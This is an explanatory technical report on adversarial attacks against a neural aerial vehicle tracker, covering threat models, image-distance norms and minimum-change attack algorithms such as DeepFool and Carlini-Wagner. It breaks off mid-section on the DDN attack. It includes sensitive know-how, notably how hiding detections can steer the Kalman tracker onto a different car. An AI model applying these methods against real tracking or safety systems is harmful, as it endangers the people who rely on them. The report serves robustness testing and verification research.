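# Smallest-change attacks as a threat model for neural vehicle tracking

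## The vehicle tracker and the adversary it faces

A vehicle tracker takes a video and works out where a chosen vehicle is in each frame. Many trackers first detect the vehicles in the picture with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. An attacker can change such a network's output by altering an image slightly, sometimes by too little for anyone to see, and this weakness is well documented. A common way to measure how hard the attack is is to search for the smallest change that works and report its size.

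In 2020, researchers at the University of Liverpool, Queen's University Belfast and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl, part of the UK Ministry of Defence) tried adversarial attacks on a system that tracks cars from the air. The system is a useful case because neural networks are only part of it. They locate the vehicles, and a Kalman filter, a much older algorithm for estimating the state of a moving object, links the locations into a path. If a network misses a car in one frame, the filter may still keep track of it. The smallest change that fools the network is therefore at best a partial measure of how hard it is to make the system lose a car, which also depends on how the tracker works and what the adversary can do to it.

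### Adversarial examples and threat models

A computer stores a grey-scale image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Writing out the grid row by row turns it into a list, so a patch of 21 by 21 pixels is a list of 441 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a label. The most important classifier in this report takes a small patch of aerial video and labels it, in effect, "moving vehicle" or "no moving vehicle".

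Because images are lists of numbers, any two images of the same size have a distance between them, and mathematicians have several standard formulas, called norms, for computing it. That gives "a small change" a precise meaning. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, start from an image $x_1$ that a network $N$ labels correctly. Another image $x_2$ is an adversarial example if

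$$\|x_1 - x_2\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad N(x_1) \neq N(x_2).$$

The first condition keeps the distance between the two images within a small fixed limit, epsilon, where $p$ specifies the norm. The second requires the network to label them differently. The definition does not refer to human vision. It also implicitly assumes that an image this close to a picture of a car is still a picture of a car, which is hard to dispute when epsilon is small but becomes easier to dispute as epsilon grows.

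An adversarial example matters only if somebody wants the wrong answer and can get the altered image into the system. Security engineers describe these conditions in a threat model, which states what the adversary is trying to achieve, what they know about the system, which part of it they can reach, and what limits they work under. Someone who has broken into the aircraft's computer may be able to set any pixel to any value. Someone with a pot of paint can change only the roof of a car and can't control the angle of the sun. A network that withstands painted roofs could therefore still fail when an adversary can edit the image directly.

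### Finding vehicles from the air

The aerial tracking system works on wide-area motion imagery, or WAMI. *HM-Net* (2021), a paper on a different WAMI detector, describes WAMI as monitoring an area several kilometres across with an airborne sensor that combines multiple cameras. The Liverpool group used a public WAMI dataset, WPAFB 2009, named after Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. The US Air Force Research Laboratory lists the dataset on its Sensor Data Management System website.

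The dataset combines the views of six optical sensors into single images that cover about 35 square kilometres. It has 1,025 frames at 1.25 frames a second, or around 13 minutes, split into 512 for training and 513 for testing. Human annotators marked every vehicle and its path. The group chose a resolution of 12,000 by 10,000 pixels from the several available. At this resolution, each pixel is roughly half a metre across on the ground, and vehicles measure less than 10 by 10 pixels. Zhou and Maskell, who built the original detector at Liverpool, note in *Detecting and Tracking Small Moving Objects in Wide Area Motion Imagery* (2019) that a 100-pixel vehicle is hard to tell from the background on appearance alone.

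The frame rate adds to the difficulty. At 1.25 frames a second, a car doing 50 kilometres an hour travels about 11 metres between frames, or some 20 pixels, which is more than twice its own length. As *Vehicle Tracking in Wide Area Motion Imagery via Stochastic Progressive Association* (2017) points out, a vehicle in WAMI therefore typically doesn't overlap its previous position, as it would in ordinary video at 30 frames a second. This is one reason such systems rely on tracking by detection, in which the system first finds the vehicles in each frame and then works out which one it was following. A detection is a location at which the networks report a vehicle in one frame. A track is the sequence of estimated locations of one vehicle over successive frames. Linking detections into a track can go wrong even when every detection is right, because a busy road has many other vehicles that could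 be mistaken for the one being followed.

Detection begins by compensating for the aircraft's motion. Software matches distinctive points in successive frames, computes the geometric transformation between the frames, and uses this to align the last few frames with the new one. It then combines four or five aligned frames into a background image, which shows the scene without its traffic. (Sun and colleagues describe this background as the median of the earlier frames, but their printed formula is a mean. Zhou and Maskell also use the median.) The software subtracts the background from the new frame and flags possible movement wherever the difference exceeds a threshold.

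Zhou and Maskell deliberately set that threshold low because later stages don't search for vehicles missed at this one, while the networks can still reject false alarms. There are many false alarms, caused by poor alignment, changes in light, and tall buildings and trees that appear to shift as the camera moves past.

A first neural network classifies each candidate as vehicle or non-vehicle. Its input for each candidate is a window of 21 by 21 pixels from the current frame and the same patch of ground in the three previous frames, which makes 21 × 21 × 4, or 1,764, numbers. The earlier frames are included because a moving vehicle leaves a pattern over time, such as bare road in one frame and a vehicle in the next two. Four frames are enough because a vehicle usually crosses the window in fewer. The network produces two scores that add up to one, and in their experiments Zhou and Maskell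 counted a window as containing a vehicle when the vehicle score reached 0.8. They trained the network on 500,000 windows with a moving vehicle and two million without.

In heavy traffic, several cars can merge into one blob, and one car can break up into several. When blobs lie very close together, or a blob is larger than 20 by 20 pixels, the system passes the area to a second network. This network takes a 45 by 45 pixel window over the same four frames and returns a coarse map of 15 by 15 values, whose peaks mark the positions of vehicles.

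On the full test images, 94.1% of the detections from Zhou and Maskell's detector matched a real moving vehicle to within 10 pixels, and the detector found 89.1% of the moving vehicles. Those are good figures for targets this small, but they cover only moving vehicles. Zhou and Maskell left out every vehicle that moved less than 0.8 metres between frames, which cut the annotated positions in the test video from 1,145,779 to 460,386. A car waiting at a traffic light fades into the background, and the detector misses roughly one moving vehicle in nine even without an attack, so the method that links detections together must routinely handle gaps.

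### One cycle of the Kalman filter

Sun and colleagues used a single Kalman filter that follows one vehicle, whereas Zhou and Maskell had tested their detector with an algorithm that follows many at once. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a paper about attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars, calls the Kalman filter the most common algorithm for object tracking and notes that it tolerates missing frames and occasional bad detections. The open-source driving platforms Apollo and Autoware use it.

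The filter keeps an estimate of the vehicle's state, $s$, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The state consists of two position coordinates, in pixels, and two velocity components, in pixels per frame. The uncertainty is a 4 × 4 covariance matrix, $P$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each component of the state, and the other entries record how errors in one component vary with errors in another. An operator starts a track by marking a point. The initial velocity estimate is zero, and the initial standard deviations are 30 pixels for each position coordinate and 20 pixels per frame for each velocity component. The filter then repeats the same cycle for every new frame.

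The filter first predicts. It moves the vehicle forward on the assumption that speed and direction stay nearly constant:

$$\hat{s}_k = F s_{k-1}, \qquad \hat{P}_k = F P_{k-1} F^{T} + Q.$$

The matrix $F$ adds the velocity to the position. $Q$ adds uncertainty to every prediction to allow for braking, accelerating and turning.

Next comes the search for a detection that could be the vehicle. The matrix $H$ picks the position out of the state, so $H\hat{s}_k$ is the predicted location. The tracker takes $z_k$, the detection nearest to that location, and computes

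$$D_k = \sqrt{(z_k - H\hat{s}_k)^{T} S_k^{-1} (z_k - H\hat{s}_k)}, \qquad S_k = H\hat{P}_k H^{T} + R.$$

$R$ represents the detector's own error, for which Sun and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of 5 pixels. $S_k$ therefore combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the detection, and $D_k$ measures the gap between the two in units of the expected error. The tracker accepts the detection if $D_k$ is 2 or less, and the region where this holds is the gate. The tracker does not use the vehicle's appearance to choose, so if the detector misses the right car and another car is the nearest one inside the gate, the tracker takes the other car.

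Finally the filter updates its estimate with the detection it has accepted:

$$K_k = \hat{P}_k H^{T} S_k^{-1}, \qquad s_k = \hat{s}_k + K_k (z_k - H\hat{s}_k), \qquad P_k = (I - K_k H)\hat{P}_k.$$

The Kalman gain, $K_k$, sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the detection. The estimate moves nearly the whole way when the prediction is very uncertain, and less when the detector is noisy. The last equation reduces the uncertainty, since a detection adds information.

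With the settings that Sun and colleagues suggest, and time counted in frames, the gate in the first frame is a circle about 73 pixels in radius. It tightens as detections come in and settles at about 17 pixels after half a dozen frames. By then the gain for position is close to two thirds, so a wrong detection 15 pixels from the predicted location would pull the estimate about 10 pixels off. It would also distort the estimated velocity, so the next prediction would start from the wrong place and head in a slightly wrong direction.

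When no detection lies in the gate, the filter skips the update and uses the prediction as the new estimate. Each prediction adds uncertainty, which accumulates without an update to reduce it. With the same settings, the gate grows from 17 pixels to about 25 after one missed frame, 34 after two and 45 after three, when it covers nearly seven times its settled area. If the uncertainty passes a preset limit, the system drops the track.

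It is sensible for the filter to widen its search when the detector briefly loses the car, because the car may have braked or turned. But 45 pixels is more than 20 metres of ground, and on a busy road a circle of that radius can hold several other vehicles, so the wider search also lets the track jump to another car.

### The adversary

The motivation for attacking this system came from software certification. To certify safety-critical software, engineers have to show how thoroughly their tests exercise the program. Several certification documents and standards, including DO-178C for aviation and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, recommend a measure called modified condition/decision coverage, which roughly means showing that each condition in a program affects the decision it feeds into. Some of the same researchers had adapted this measure to neural networks in a tool called DeepConcolic, which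 generates test images and finds adversarial examples in the process. Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether the faults such a tool finds in a network still matter once the network is part of a larger system, and whether the combination introduces new uncertainties. Using an adversary to make the network err is a convenient way to investigate both questions.

Dstl funded the original detector through a project on triaging wide-area surveillance data, and the Ministry of Defence part-funded the 2020 work on its reliability. Within the year, the group moved from testing the tracker to verifying it, which means trying to establish what it does under every attack of a given kind. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) presented this as the first study of its type in *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics*. A longer paper, *Formal Verification of Robustness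 and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (2020), gives the fullest account of the adversary. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) published the journal version under the same title.

The adversary's immediate goal is to make a visible vehicle go undetected. They start from an image in which the network correctly reports a vehicle and compute an altered one in which it reports none. They cannot make the network report a vehicle on an empty road, and the longer paper also excludes attacks that shift a vehicle's reported position, on the grounds that the tracking system has a comprehensive mechanism to prevent such errors. The adversary can still redirect the tracker to a different car because of the nearest-detection rule. If they hide the tracked car and any others closer to the predicted location than the car they want followed, the tracker will pick that car, provided it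 lies inside the gate.

To plan this, the adversary needs to know where the gate will be. We assume the adversary knows the filter's parameters ($F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$) and can use them with the detections to run the filter's equations. The adversary also knows the structure and weights of the neural networks, which makes this a white-box threat model. DeepConcolic, for example, tests a network using its known structure and parameters. Assuming this much knowledge favors the attacker, which is the right way to err in a safety test, because a tracker that withstands an adversary with full knowledge will also withstand one who has the same access but knows less.

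The adversary's access is narrower. It can intercept and alter images on their way into the networks, but it cannot change the detections that come out or tamper with the filter. Sun and colleagues say only that the interception happens "in a limited way" and do not explain how an adversary could achieve it. The point of entry matters because the system uses each frame first as the current frame and then as history, both in the windows for the next three frames and in the background model. Tampering with the camera feed would disturb all of these together, whereas the verification model treats the image around each detection as a separate target and measures the change to each one separately.

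The size of the change to the images limits the adversary. Sun and colleagues cap the total change to the image sequence at a small fixed amount and check whether any attack within the cap can push the track too far from its original course. The longer paper instead examines how much change the adversary needs. It calls the amount for a single image the payoff, which is slightly confusing because the word usually means a gain, and measures it as the distance between the original image and the altered one.

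## Measuring an adversary's cost as the distance between two images

In *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*, the formula for the payoff is $\|\tilde{x} - x\|_p$, where $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one. It leaves $p$ open, and a different $p$ can make a different attack the cheapest. (The paper does settle on $p = 2$ for tracks, but there it is measuring the distance between two estimated states of the vehicle, not between two images.)

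### Four measures of a change

Subtract an original window from the altered one and the result is a list of differences, $\delta$, with one entry for each of the 1,764 values that the tracker's first network receives. Assume that each value runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. For any $p$ of 1 or more, the norm of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}.$$

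With $p = 1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes. With $p = 2$ it is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended from two or three dimensions to 1,764. As $p$ grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the limit, L-infinity, is the largest change to any one value. L0 counts the values that changed at all. It isn't a true norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same, but people who write about attacks still call it one.

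An ordinary 8-bit image has 255 steps between black and white. If the adversary makes a faint change to the whole window, shifting each of its 1,764 values by eight steps, or 8/255, the distance between the original and the altered window is 0.031 in L-infinity, 1.32 in L2 (8/255 times 42, the square root of 1,764) and 55.3 in L1. If the adversary instead turns a single black pixel white in one of the four frames, the distance is 1 in all three.

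The white-pixel change is 32 times as large as the faint change in L-infinity, but the faint change is 55 times as large as the white-pixel change in L1. In L2 the two are nearly the same size. Which attack counts as smaller therefore depends on the norm. An algorithm that minimises L-infinity will tend to produce faint changes spread over the whole window, whereas one that minimises L0 will look for a few pixels to change drastically.

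### The smallest change and the fixed budget

Once the norm is settled, the adversary's problem for one image is to find

$$d_p(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad N(x + \delta) \neq N(x),$$

where $x + \delta$ must still be a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. The $\delta$ that solves this is the minimal perturbation. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, present the same problem, with a limit on the size of the change added, as the common way to write down what an adversary wants. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) distinguishes an attack that accepts any wrong label from one that steers towards a chosen label, but the tracker's first network has only two labels, so there the two come to the same thing.

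The minimal perturbation takes the image to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one answer to the other. (Strictly, the adversary has to go slightly past it.) The boundary's position depends partly on a setting outside the network. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* gives each window the label with the higher score, which puts the boundary at a vehicle score of 0.5. Zhou and Maskell's detector required a score of 0.8. Under their rule an adversary only has to push the score below 0.8, so the smallest change that hides the same car from the same network is never larger than under the 0.5 rule and is usually smaller.

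Sun and colleagues had instead asked whether any change within a budget epsilon, fixed in advance, succeeds against the tracker. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows, so as epsilon rises the answer switches from no to yes only once, at $d_p(x)$. Knowing the answer for every epsilon would therefore give the size of the minimal perturbation. For L-infinity on a 0 to 1 scale, testing just eight budgets, each chosen to halve the remaining range, would determine the distance to within one grey level. Conversely, knowing the distance answers the question for every budget. If the distance is 0.02, some change succeeds within any budget above 0.02, and none succeeds within a smaller budget.

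This measure assumes that the smallest distance can be computed exactly, which is hard for a neural network. An attack algorithm finds a change that fools the network, but it may not be the smallest one, so the distance it returns is an upper bound on the true minimum.

The drops in a classifier's accuracy as the attack budget grows give a rough histogram of minimal distances over a set of images. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) attacked ordinary image classifiers with four L-infinity budgets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One classifier labelled 91.7% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 39.2% at a budget of 1/255, 6.5% at 2/255 and practically zero at 4/255. The attack could therefore reach the boundary within one grey level for just over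 half of all the images, and needed between one and two levels for another third.

Redgrave and Czajka had to run the attack separately at each budget. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) points out that a minimum-norm attack yields the entire curve of accuracy against budget in one run, since it records a distance for every image. The whole curve is useful because a single budget can give a misleading ranking. On the same photographs, a larger network trained with Redgrave and Czajka's own defence was more accurate than one trained with a standard defence at 1/255 (81.3% against 80.1%), but less accurate at 8/255 (36.5% against 45.5%).

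### The linear case

For one kind of classifier the minimal perturbation has an exact formula. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

It answers "vehicle" when $f(x)$ is positive and "no vehicle" when it is negative, so the boundary is where $f(x) = 0$. To get there, the adversary needs a change with $w \cdot \delta = -f(x)$. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits how far a change of a given size can move the score:

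$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The left-hand side has to equal $|f(x)|$, so no successful change can be smaller than $|f(x)| / \|w\|_q$. For every $p$ some change attains this bound exactly, provided the limits on pixel values don't get in the way, and therefore

$$d_p(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

The norm with exponent $q$ is the dual of the norm with exponent $p$. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other.

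Suppose a classifier has two inputs, with weights of 3 and 4, and a score of 10, ignoring the limits on pixel values for simplicity. In L2, the norm of the weights is 5, so the distance is 10/5 = 2. The adversary attains it by changing the inputs in proportion to their weights, by −1.2 and −1.6. In L-infinity, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 10/7, or about 1.43. L-infinity counts only the largest change, so the adversary lowers both inputs by the full 1.43. In L1, the dual norm is the larger weight, 4, so the distance is 10/4 = 2.5. L1 counts every unit of change equally, so the adversary puts all of the change into the second input, where it has the most effect.

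| Change to the two inputs | Cost in L1 | Cost in L2 | Cost in L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 and −1.6 | 2.80 | **2.00** | 1.60 |
| −1.43 and −1.43 | 2.86 | 2.02 | **1.43** |
| 0 and −2.5 | **2.50** | 2.50 | 2.50 |

All three changes bring the score to exactly zero, and each is the cheapest in one column only.

The differences are far greater with as many inputs as the tracker has. A linear classifier might take the 1,764 values of a window, give each a weight of plus or minus 0.1, and score a particular window at 5. The L-infinity distance is then only 5/176.4, or 0.028, about seven grey levels, because small changes to all 1,764 values add up. The L2 distance is 1.19 and the L1 distance is 50. Pixel values are limited, so no single value can move by 50. An adversary who wants to change as few values as possible would have to push at least 50 of them from one end of the scale to the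 other.

The formula is not exact for a neural network, because the network's boundary curves. Over a short enough distance, however, a linear function usually approximates the network well, so DeepFool, one of the two algorithms behind the tracker's payoffs, applies the formula repeatedly.

### Comparing one cost with another

No fixed factor converts a distance in one norm to a distance in another. For the tracker's window, the L2 norm of a change can be from 1 to 42 times its L-infinity norm, depending on how widely the change is spread.

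The pixel scale matters too. Some software stores brightness as 0 to 1 and some as 0 to 255, and switching from the first to the second multiplies every L1, L2 and L-infinity distance by 255 but doesn't change L0. For example, if a change to one of the tracker's windows has an L2 distance of 3 and is spread evenly, each value moves by 3/42 on a 0 to 1 scale, or 18 grey levels, which would be hard to miss. On a 0 to 255 scale, each value moves by 0.07 of a grey level.

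L2 distance also grows with the size of the input, even when each value changes by the same amount. The tracker's second network takes a larger window, with 45 × 45 × 4 = 8,100 values. Changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 2.82, over twice the 1.32 for the smaller window, although the change is equally faint in both. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, the distance is about 12.2. A larger L2 distance can therefore mean only that the network takes a larger image. L-infinity does not have this problem. Dividing the L2 distance by the square root of the number of values removes most of the effect by giving a typical change per value, but the result does not show whether the adversary changed every value slightly or a few values a lot.

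### Why researchers use norms

The definition of an adversarial example assumes that a nearby image still shows the same thing. Researchers can't put "what a person would see" into an optimisation problem, so they use closeness in a norm as a substitute. According to Sheatsley and colleagues, bounding the norm began with attacks on images, where the changes were invisible to people but still affected the model.

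Norms are also convenient because a computer can evaluate one almost instantly and an algorithm can work out which direction reduces it. Asking people is slower, although *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) built human judgements into the search and found that it needed only a few rounds. The same paper argues that the usual assumption about norms is unfounded, because closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

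### What people notice

Some norms match human judgments of image damage more closely than others. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) altered each of 12 photographs with six attacks at five strengths, producing 360 images. Eighteen people saw each altered image beside its original and rated the damage on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". After fitting a curve to allow for different scales, Fezza and colleagues found a correlation with the ratings of 0.914 for L2, 0.885 for L0 and 0.517 for L-infinity.

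They conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring visible damage, which seems too harsh on L2. Its rank correlation was 0.958, higher than that of most of the 15 specialised image-quality measures they tested. One of the best of those, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is calculated from the mean squared difference between the images, so for pictures of a single size it is L2 on another scale. But their alterations ranged from invisible to gross, and almost any sensible measure will roughly order the images correctly over a range that wide. Predicting which of two faint changes somebody will spot is much harder. The poor result for L-infinity makes sense, because a large maximum change can mean one odd pixel or a ruined picture.

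L-infinity distance matches what people notice better when only the budget varies. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people photographs of birds, each in an unaltered version and at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and asked whether an attack had altered each one. People nearly always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted a majority of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The participants had just seen examples of altered and unaltered pictures, so someone glancing at a screen would presumably notice less.

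A newer experiment gives a very different figure, so 8/255 should not be taken as the point at which people start to notice an attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that process both images and text, reports that participants who were also told to look for alterations flagged 27.4% of the attacked images at a budget of 8 grey levels and 42% at 16. The pictures and the attack were different from those in the earlier experiment, and evidently both matter a good deal.

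A second test in the same paper held the L-infinity budget at 16 and compared four attacks. Ten people each looked at 40 images and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages show that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are. They are not detection rates, because all 40 images were altered and participants had to pick exactly half.

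For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts voted on how much change was too faint to perceive, separately for each type of attack. They chose limits of 16/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2, 20 for L1 and one altered pixel for L0. These limits do not represent a common threshold. In an image with more than about 1,000 values, shifting every value by 16/255 would meet the L-infinity limit but exceed the L2 limit.

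Some researchers have replaced the norm with a distance learned from human judgements. The best-known, LPIPS, feeds both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to people's opinions of which images look alike. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used it to define a threat model in which the adversary can change an image only up to a set LPIPS distance. But the measure is itself a neural network, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes people can't see often reverse which of two images such metrics rate as closer to a third.

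LPIPS is still useful as a second measure. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at L-infinity budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured 0.067 for its own attack at 8/255, compared with 0.006 and 0.074 for two harmless edits, resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG and cropping two pixels then resizing. Neither paper calls its changes imperceptible. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that when two attacks have about the same L1 distance, the one that caps large changes to individual pixels is closer to the original on learned measures, though the paper does not claim that people would find that attack harder to see.

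### Whether the picture still shows the same thing

The norm is supposed to reflect whether the label stays correct as well as whether the change is visible, but it can be too large or too small. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which hardly anyone would notice but which has a large norm because it changes many pixel values. Removing a few important edges has a small norm but can change what people see.

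The second failure is a practical concern in aerial video because the vehicles are so small. At half a metre per pixel, a typical car covers about 9 by 4 pixels. Suppose it is lighter than the road by a quarter of the brightness scale. Replacing it with road in the current frame changes 36 values by 0.25 each, a distance of 0.25 in L-infinity, 9 in L1 and 1.5 in L2. The L2 distance is barely more than that from shifting every pixel in the window by eight grey levels. If the network labels the bare road correctly, the minimal perturbation for that window has an L2 size of at most 1.5, however good the network is.

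Either attack would satisfy an adversary who can intercept the images, since the tracker loses the car both times. Someone assessing the network would count only the faint shift as causing a mistake, because it leaves the car in the picture, whereas "no vehicle" is the right answer after the repainting.

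## Algorithms that search for the smallest change

The Liverpool group defined the payoff as the distance that a particular algorithm needs, and it used two algorithms. DeepFool, an attack from 2015, looks for a small change directly, while DeepConcolic, the testing tool, finds one only in the course of testing a network. Several attacks published since 2015 find smaller changes than DeepFool does, so they can give the same image a lower payoff.

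### Why the search is hard

For a neural network, the linear formula holds only approximately and only close to the image, so an attack has to search for the curved boundary. The search uses the scores that determine the label, because the label itself does not change until the image crosses the boundary. Below, $f(x)$ is the network's vehicle score minus its non-vehicle score, so the network reports a vehicle when $f(x)$ is positive.

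The gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, lists how fast $f$ changes with each input value. Computing $f$ takes a forward pass through the network, and computing the gradient takes a backward pass. Researchers call each pass a query and count queries to measure how much work an attack does.

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an image, so an algorithm that follows it can miss the smallest change. Suppose the vehicle score falls gently to the right and reaches zero after three units, while to the left it rises a little and then drops below zero after one unit. The algorithm goes right and stops three units away, although a change of one unit to the left would have been enough. This can't happen in a convex problem, because a search that has run out of small improvements has found the best answer. The search for a minimal perturbation is not convex, because the images that a network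 labels "no vehicle" can form a region with dents and holes, or several separate regions, and the closest one may lie in a direction that the gradient doesn't point to.

An algorithm cannot try every direction. The tracker's window has 1,764 values, and just choosing whether to raise or lower each one gives 2^1,764 combinations, a number with 532 digits.

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that works, and the true minimum could be much smaller. A failed attack shows even less, since a better search might have succeeded within the same distance. Ruling out smaller changes requires a proof that covers every change within some distance, and attacks don't provide one.

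### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built their attack by applying the linear formula over and over. At the current point $x_i$, the algorithm replaces $f$ with the linear function that has the same value and the same gradient there. It then moves straight to the point where that linear function is zero:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i).$$

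The length of the step is $|f(x_i)| / \|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2$, which is the linear distance formula with the gradient in place of the weights. The new point usually isn't on the real boundary, so the algorithm computes a new gradient and repeats until the label changes. With more than two labels, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival label and steps toward the nearest one. For norms other than L2, it divides by the dual norm of the gradient, as in the linear formula.

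A case with two inputs shows how this can miss. Take

$$f(x) = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 - 4,$$

whose boundary is an ellipse four units wide and two high. Start outside it at (3, 1) and ignore the limits on pixel values.

| Current point | $f$ | Gradient | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 9 | (6, 8) | (−0.54, −0.72) |
| (2.46, 0.28) | 2.37 | (4.92, 2.24) | (−0.40, −0.18) |
| (2.06, 0.10) | 0.29 | (4.12, 0.79) | (−0.07, −0.01) |
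| (1.99, 0.09) | 0.005 | (3.99, 0.69) | almost none |

The search ends about 1.36 from where it started. The nearest boundary point, (1.91, 0.30), is about 1.30 from the starting point, so DeepFool's change is 5% larger than the minimum. In this example, every step also stops slightly short of the ellipse. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the final change by 1.02 to push it over the boundary, which here increases the distance to 1.39, or 7% above the minimum.

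This problem is easy because the inside of an ellipse is convex, so there is no false minimum to get stuck in. DeepFool misses the smallest change because each step takes the shortest route from the current point, while the goal is to minimise the distance from the original one. The first step went too far down, and none of the later steps corrected it.

This kind of error can be detected geometrically, because the line from the nearest boundary point back to the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. In the example, DeepFool's line is about 32 degrees off. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) notes that DeepFool provably reaches the boundary under certain conditions, but that the proof does not cover the angle. The paper's own version, SuperDeepFool, adds a projection that turns the change towards the right angle.

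Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues said that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, though they believed its changes were close to it. Two of the tracker researchers, Huang and Sun, also knew this. They co-wrote *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes DeepFool as a very effective heuristic that does not guarantee minimum distortion.

### Penalising the size of the change

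The oldest approach turns two aims, a wrong label and a small change, into one number to minimise. Christian Szegedy and colleagues used it in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, the 2014 conference paper that made adversarial examples widely known. For a chosen wrong label $t$, they minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2 + J(x + \delta,\, t)$$

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. $J$ is the loss, the measure of error that training normally reduces, and here it is low when the network confidently answers $t$. The constant $c$ sets how heavily size counts. If it is too high, the optimiser prefers a tiny change that doesn't fool the network. If it is too low, the change is larger than necessary. The attack therefore has to solve the problem repeatedly with different values of $c$.

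Their optimiser, L-BFGS, updates the change by

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta B g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the whole objective, $\eta$ is a step length and $B$ is a matrix that corrects for curvature, which the algorithm estimates from its recent steps.

DeepFool was partly a response to the slowness of the penalty method. On four small networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the penalty method's changes were between 4% and 30% larger than DeepFool's on average. On one of those networks, the penalty method took more than 50 seconds per image and DeepFool took 1.1. They also tested the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step. On GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, that method's changes were about 25 times as large as DeepFool's. This comparison favours DeepFool because it measures changes in L2, while the sign method's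 equal steps suit L-infinity, and because it uses one step size for every image.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner improved the penalty method in 2017. With only two labels, their L2 attack minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(Z_v(x') - Z_n(x'),\, -\kappa\big), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1).$$

$Z_v$ and $Z_n$ are the raw scores for vehicle and non-vehicle, before the network converts them into two numbers that add up to one. The loss that Szegedy and colleagues used keeps falling after the label has changed, which favours larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner's second term stops falling once the wrong label leads by a margin $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa$ to zero gives the smallest changes. The optimiser adjusts $w$ instead of the pixels, and since tanh lies between −1 and 1, $x'$ is always a valid image.

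The update comes from Adam, an optimiser that people mostly use for training networks:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon_0}.$$

Here $m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After each full run, the attack lowers $c$ if the run succeeded and raises $c$ if the run failed. It keeps the smallest successful change.

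On the ellipse, this kind of objective does better than DeepFool. If the second term is $c \cdot \max(f(x'), 0)$ and $c$ is 0.5, the lowest point of the objective is (2, 0.33), which is 1.20 from the start and still outside the ellipse, so the attack fails. Once $c$ reaches about 0.574, the lowest point is the nearest boundary point, 1.30 away. The objective includes the distance from the original image throughout, so the optimiser can undo a bad early step. With a neural network, it can still settle in a local minimum that isn't the smallest change, and the repeated runs take a lot of computation. Most implementations allow 10,000 steps for each value of $c$.

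### Adjusting the budget during the search

Later attacks drop the constant $c$. They keep a budget, as a fixed-budget attack does, but change it at every step. Jérôme Rony and colleagues introduced the idea for L2 in 2019 with an attack called decoupled direction and norm, or DDN. Each step moves the change a set length $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the vehicle score fastest, then rescales the result to the current budget:

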